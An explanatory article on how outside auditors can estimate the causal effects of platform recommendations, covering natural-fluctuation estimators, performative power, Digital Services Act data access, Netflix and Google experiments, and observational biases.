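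The ordering is more secure, since EASE ranks above the random recommender in every comparison. Cheng and colleagues conclude that EASE learns to exploit echo chambers to raise ratings. However, these figures are mean ratings under one topic, and steerability is a difference between two actions. Cheng and colleagues also do not report the unadjusted average under EASE, so the test does not show how much confounding the adjustment removed. The test uses 751 observations of one person, which would take more than 14 years to collect at one per week. A real auditor would have to pool data from many users, and this test does not include the lasting differences in taste between them.

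### Avocado prices

The preprint's main test on real data, which moved to an appendix in 2024, uses the avocado sales mentioned earlier, with price as the action. The data cover the Southeast and Great Lakes regions of the United States from 2015 to 2018. Cheng and colleagues call the data biweekly, but the description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, refers to weekly retail scans.

Adjusting for one earlier period, they estimated average log demand at 14.95 when the price is high and 15.11 when it is low. High prices therefore reduce sales by about 15 per cent. Adjusting for three periods gave almost the same answer. With five periods, the high-price estimate became undefined. With nine, empty cells accounted for 25.9 per cent of the probability for high prices and 19.7 per cent for low ones.

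They also tried double machine learning, a method from the economist Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues. It uses half the data to predict both price and demand from the confounders, then regresses the errors in demand on the errors in price in the other half. D'Amour and colleagues warn that such flexible methods are highly sensitive to poor overlap. In the avocado data, though, longer histories barely changed the variance of double machine learning but increased that of the adjustment estimator.

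Part of that rise may be an artefact of how Cheng and colleagues handled empty cells in the bootstrap. They set the average log demand in those cells to zero, which is equivalent to selling one avocado. With nine periods, this would lower the high-price estimate by about 3.9 and the low-price estimate by about 3.0, widening the gap between them by 0.9. With one period, the gap was only 0.16. They acknowledge that the zeros could distort the results.

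Cheng and colleagues took their bias check from the biostatistician Maya Petersen and her co-authors. It treats the estimate from the full dataset as the truth and measures how far the average estimate over resamples departs from it. The bias was small for short histories and larger for long ones. But nobody knows the true elasticity in this market, and the check cannot detect bias from a confounder that the full-data estimate also fails to account for. For example, if sellers raise prices before a holiday because they expect high demand, last week's sales may not reflect that expectation.

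*Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) describes shrinking the set of confounders as one of several ways to get an answer that the data can support by moving further from the original question. The avocado results show that the data can support such an answer, but they do not support the conclusion by Cheng and colleagues that the one-period model is also "accurately modeling reality".

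### When older history matters

In another simulation, Cheng and colleagues broke the Markovian assumption by letting viewing and recommendations from two steps back affect current viewing directly. They varied the strength of these older influences from zero to about 1,000 times that of the ordinary ones. They compared the two-stage regression, which ignores the older influences, with double machine learning, which adjusts for them. Each run had 256 samples, and viewing and recommendations had the same number of dimensions.

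The two-stage regression had the smaller error from about 8 dimensions upward when the older influences were no stronger than the ordinary ones, and from about 77 dimensions upward when they were at least ten times as strong. With a small sample, ignoring real influences can therefore lead to less error than trying to estimate too many of them.

However, the comparison puts double machine learning at a disadvantage, so the two-stage regression can outperform it and still be very inaccurate. The paper's list of confounders for double machine learning repeats one item, but appears to mean $x_0$, $u_0$ and $x_1$. In the simulation, those three determine $u_1$ exactly, so a perfect fit would leave no variation in the action from which to estimate its effect. At 77 dimensions, the method also has to fit 231 confounders with half the sample, or 128 observations.

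The thresholds also depend on the number of dimensions relative to the sample size. If the same ratio holds for larger samples, an auditor with 10,000 users would reach the lower threshold only with more than 300 dimensions. An auditor with ten categories of video and plentiful records therefore has no reason, based on the simulation, to ignore older history.

This was also the only test of the two-stage regression's accuracy, and it used data generated from linear equations. The RecLab and avocado tests used other estimators. No test used records from a real platform or compared an estimate with the result of a randomized experiment on real users.

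## What can an auditor use the method for, and when is another method better?

Cheng and colleagues suggest using the method to monitor platforms from the outside and to support investigations of digital markets. A market investigator wants to know how much power a company has, which is a broader question than how some extra recommendations affect consumption. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a measure that connects the two questions in *Performative Power*.

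### From an effect to a measure of power

Competition authorities traditionally define a market and then look at a company's share of it, or at how far the company's prices exceed its costs. Hardt and colleagues point out that both approaches are hard to apply to platforms, because accounts are usually free, many account holders are inactive, and nobody knows what the profit margin would be in a competitive market. They propose instead measuring how much a company could change people's behaviour.

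Suppose a platform has $N$ users. Let $z_i$ be user $i$'s behaviour under the current algorithm, $\Phi$ the set of changes the platform could make, and $z_i(\phi)$ the user's behaviour if it made the change $\phi$. Performative power is

$$P=\sup_{\phi\in\Phi}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z_i,\,z_i(\phi))\big].$$

The function dist measures how far apart two behaviours are, and sup stands for the largest average change that any available action could cause.

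An investigator doesn't have to find the most powerful action. $P$ is at least as large as the average change under every $\phi$ in the set, so the effect of any one feasible action is a lower bound. If behaviour means viewing hours and distance means the absolute difference, then

$$P\;\ge\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}\,|z_i(\phi)-z_i|\;\ge\;\Big|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}\,[z_i(\phi)-z_i]\Big|.$$

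The last step holds because increases and decreases can cancel in the average change, but not in the average size of the change.

Steerability compares giving everyone $u$ with giving everyone $u'$, whereas performative power measures change from the present, when different users get different recommendations. Because $m(u)$ and $m(u')$ are $|S(u,u')|$ apart, today's average viewing must differ from at least one of them by $|S(u,u')|/2$ or more. If the platform could switch everyone to either $u$ or $u'$, then $P \ge |S(u,u')|/2$.

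In the cooking example, steerability is one hour and users now watch five hours on average. Giving everyone many recommendations would raise the average to 5.5 hours, so performative power $P$ is at least half an hour. If the platform could swap the two groups' recommendations, $P$ would be at least one hour, because every user's viewing would change by an hour even though the average would stay at five.

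A lower bound can show that a platform has power, but a small one does not rule out greater power, because some other action might have a larger effect. The bound may also exceed the true value if the estimate behind it is biased, as in the earlier example with Anna and Ben, where an unrecorded habit nearly doubles the estimate. Even without such bias, an investigator should use the lower end of the confidence interval.

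An auditor who applies individual effects to a whole population must also assume that one user's recommendations don't affect what another user watches. Hardt and colleagues make this assumption when they reuse a study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. In that study, moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised its clicks per impression by 0.0048, or 21 per cent of the second slot's usual rate. Hardt and colleagues take this increase as a lower bound on the search engine's power over clicks.

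Hardt and colleagues see performative power as a way to flag markets that deserve a closer look, and say that a finding of consumer harm needs further arguments. A platform that could easily shift viewing from cooking to sport would have performative power whether or not anyone was worse off.

### What the auditor needs

To use the adjustment estimator, an auditor needs each user's viewing and recommendations from last week and their viewing from this week. The two-stage regression also requires data from the week before last. The records must follow the same people over time and include recommendations they ignored, so published totals or lists of clicks are not enough. The auditor also needs data on any other signal, such as searches, that both influences the recommendations and predicts viewing.

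Finally, the auditor needs some knowledge of how the platform works. In the 2023 preprint, Cheng and colleagues count it as an advantage that an auditor who knows enough about a platform's design can verify that its action is responsive. The most useful facts would be how often the platform retrains its model and how much past data it uses. An auditor without these facts can still check the records to see whether, among users who watched the same amount last week, those who watched more the week before received different recommendations. If there is no difference, the method has no variation to use. A difference probably means that the platform uses the older data, though an unrecorded signal could produce the same pattern.

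The preprint's advice to study the period just after a shock works only if the event affects some users more than others. If a football final added an hour to everyone's viewing, it wouldn't increase the differences between users. A jump in the price of Bitcoin is more useful because only some people respond to it. But people may respond to recommendations differently during a news event than in an ordinary month.

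### Access under European law

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives some outsiders a legal route to such records. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can obtain internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. They must use it to study "systemic risks", such as risks to public health, elections or children. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. They give examples of data researchers may request, including individual histories of what people saw and did, and the data platforms use to personalize recommendations. As written, the rules cover the records the method needs.

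The Act leaves gaps, however. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a data request if it doesn't have the data, or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. Platforms must explain the design and logic of their recommender systems to regulators on request, but not to researchers, who may have to test responsiveness from the records. The Act also requires a yearly independent audit and gives the auditors access to relevant data, but their task is to check compliance with the Act. Market power is not one of the systemic risks the Act lists, so a competition authority would have to rely on its own investigative powers.

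The examples also include A/B test results. If a platform has already tested the change a researcher wants to study, those results are usually better evidence than an estimate from ordinary records.

### Effects over months, and the effect of a whole recommender

A regulator may care more about viewing over a year than about viewing next week. The example with Anna and Ben shows how much the effects can differ. If viewing is measured in hours, one extra recommendation adds 0.3 hours the following week. Keeping recommendations one higher every week eventually adds 0.6 hours a week, because half of each week's extra viewing carries over. If the platform adds one recommendation in a single week and then lets the algorithm react as usual, the extra viewing triggers more recommendations. The extra viewing adds up to about 3.7 hours after ten weeks and 30 hours in the long run.

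The auditor could calculate these totals by estimating all the coefficients of the linear model from the same records. But small errors in the coefficients can change the totals a lot. Changing the 0.3 to 0.25 and leaving the other coefficients alone reduces the long-run total from 30 hours to 5, and an error of 0.05 is smaller than the typical one for 1,000 users. The calculation also assumes that the same equations hold for the whole period.

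An auditor can learn even less from steerability about what would happen without a recommender. Few records show users with no recommendations, and without them people might search more or leave the platform. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, came closer to answering this question with Netflix's own data on about 2 million American users over 35 days in early 2025. They modelled each day as a choice between about 7,000 titles and watching nothing, with a recommendation adding to a title's appeal. They estimated that engagement would fall by 16 per cent if Netflix replaced its recommender with random recommendations, by 12 per cent if it recommended the most popular titles, and by 4 per cent if it used a type of algorithm it had used ten years earlier.

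To separate the effect of recommendations from people's tastes, the researchers relied on Netflix's practice of showing some titles at random to learn about them, so users who look alike to the system still see different titles. They then checked the model against a randomized experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix made one category of titles more prominent for five weeks and others less prominent. The model's predictions of where viewing would go when titles became less visible had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts, which supports its account of how people switch between titles. The experiment tests the 16 per cent figure less directly, because no group had entirely random recommendations.

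The Netflix results also show a limit of measuring recommendations by category. Zielnicki and colleagues compared how likely users are to watch a title recommended to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. Showing the title to an average user explained 6.8 per cent of the gap, choosing users who respond more strongly to the recommendation explained 41.9 per cent, and users' existing tastes explained the rest. In the video example, the effect of ten cooking recommendations therefore depends on which videos the algorithm picks for which users. A steerability estimate applies to the current way of picking them, which the platform could change while still recommending ten cooking videos.

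### Other sources of variation

Every method discussed here needs similar users to see different things. The methods differ in where this variation comes from and how much help they need from the platform.

| Method | Why similar users see different things | What the auditor needs from the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Natural fluctuations | Earlier changes in viewing, carried forward by the platform's memory | Individual records over several weeks |
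| Choice model, as at Netflix | Random exploration by the recommender | Detailed data on users, titles and recommendations |
| Browser extension | Random assignment by the auditor | Nothing |
| Predicting from predictions | Randomness, complexity or rounding in the predictions | Recorded predictions and the features behind them |
| Logged alternatives | A random choice between candidate items | The item not shown and its relative probability |

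The browser-extension experiment mentioned earlier comes from *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024). Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, a Chrome extension called Powermeter hid the results page, picked an arrangement at random and showed the page in that arrangement. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for people to notice. On Google, the extension either left the page unchanged or made one of six changes, such as swapping two results, hiding advertisements and shopping boxes, or both. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms.

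The researchers collected 56,971 clicks from 85 people between September 2023 and January 2024. They kept 45,625 after dropping clicks from each person's first four days and from pages the extension could not read reliably. Almost 99 per cent were on Google. Moving the top result to second place reduced its share of clicks from 43 to 24 per cent, and moving it to third place reduced its share by 27 percentage points. Google's performative power over clicks is therefore at least 0.27 for these participants' searches, if the possible actions include the move to third place.

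The design follows the Google Shopping case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion because Google had favoured its own price-comparison service, moving rivals down the search results and displaying its own service in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The design uses performative power retrospectively, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in their survey that performative power can also help investigators assess changes a platform has not yet made.

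Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that, on pages with a shopping box, demoting the top result and adding both boxes and advertisements cut its clicks by 66 per cent. They then imagined a rival that gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Google, 70 per cent of them while it ranks first or second. They concluded that Google could redirect about 30 per cent of this rival's traffic, allowing for a smaller effect in second place. But the case concerned boxes and demotion, not advertisements. With boxes but no advertisements, the measured loss of clicks was 53 per cent, which would lower the estimate of redirected traffic to about 24 per cent. Both estimates rest on few observations, since only 3.2 per cent of the clicks came from pages with a shopping box.

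*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) warns that randomized trials also rest on assumptions. Powermeter's main assumption is that rearranging one page does not change how a person behaves on the next. The Commission had to stop its experiment on Bing after a week because users noticed the worse results, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small. They also recruited their participants personally, and those people may not be typical of search users.

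Changing the page with a browser extension such as Powermeter is still more convincing than relying on natural fluctuations when an auditor can create the effect on the screen, because the auditor knows why the pages differ. An extension could similarly reorder or hide videos on a recommendation page. But Powermeter runs only in a desktop browser.

Recorded predictions can help an auditor study past data, which a browser extension cannot do. In 2022 work on predicting from predictions, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues train a second model to forecast the outcome from a person's features and the prediction they received. For a fixed predictor this fails in general, as explained earlier, but they identify three situations in which it can work. One is when the predictions are deliberately randomized, and another is when they are rounded. For example, if users get twenty cooking recommendations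 above a cut-off of five hours and ten below it, people just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical but see different pages. A jump in later viewing at the cut-off would reveal the effect.

In the third situation, the predictor is more complicated than the direct link between features and outcomes. Suppose that, without recommendations, later viewing would rise in a straight line with past viewing, while the number of recommendations follows a curve. Any matching curve in later viewing must then come from the recommendations. This conclusion depends on knowing that the direct link is simpler. The method doesn't need repeated observations of the same person, so it suits one-off decisions such as loans better than Cheng and colleagues' approach.

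If the algorithm itself makes random choices, better records can remove most of the uncertainty in estimating its effects. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) ask platforms to also log, each time they show an item, another item the user could have seen instead and how likely it was relative to the one shown. For example, an algorithm might narrow the choice for each user to one cooking video and one sport video, then pick between them with equal probability. Which video these users see is random, so the difference in later viewing between those shown cooking and those shown sport measures the effect. The auditor does not need to know why the algorithm chose those two videos, so unrecorded signals, a serious problem for the method of natural fluctuations, are not a problem here.

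Athey and colleagues say that few systems log the relative probabilities, although doing so would take few resources. A researcher cannot use the Digital Services Act to obtain probabilities that a platform never stored. Their method also fails if the algorithm is deterministic, meaning that it always shows the same item to the same kind of user. Natural fluctuations are most useful when the algorithm is deterministic and only past records are available.

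### When users choose for themselves

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, show how badly an observational study can go wrong. They examined four Twitter features that users could switch off: personalized emails, personalized push notifications, a quality filter for notifications and the algorithmic feed. In each experiment, the control group never had the feature, while the treatment group had it unless they opted out, which 1 to 10 per cent did. The researchers then imitated an observational study by ignoring the control group and comparing people who kept the feature with people who opted out. They made this comparison without adjustment and with each of three standard adjustments for users' characteristics. All four estimates were far from the experimental result for every feature, and they had the wrong sign for three.

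Horta Ribeiro (2022), in *Comments on "Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms"*, attributes this to the way people opt out. The outcome was time spent on Twitter, and people who spend more time there have more opportunities to change a setting. Those who opted out were therefore probably more active already, which made the features appear to reduce activity. He suggests matching users on their activity before they opted out, but did not test this on Twitter's data.

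In the model of Cheng and colleagues, the platform chooses the recommendations, so this exact bias does not arise, but a similar one can because people who open an app more often see more recommendations. If a user visits more often because her interest in cooking is growing, her visits bias the estimate in the same way as the recipe searches described earlier. An auditor could reduce this bias by including the number of visits in $x_t$ or measuring recommendations per visit.

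Another part of the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Comparing people who choose that version with people who don't would repeat the flawed comparison at Twitter and could bring back the original bias. An auditor could instead recruit volunteers, ask a random half of them to switch, and compare everyone who was asked, including those who ignored the request, with everyone who was not.
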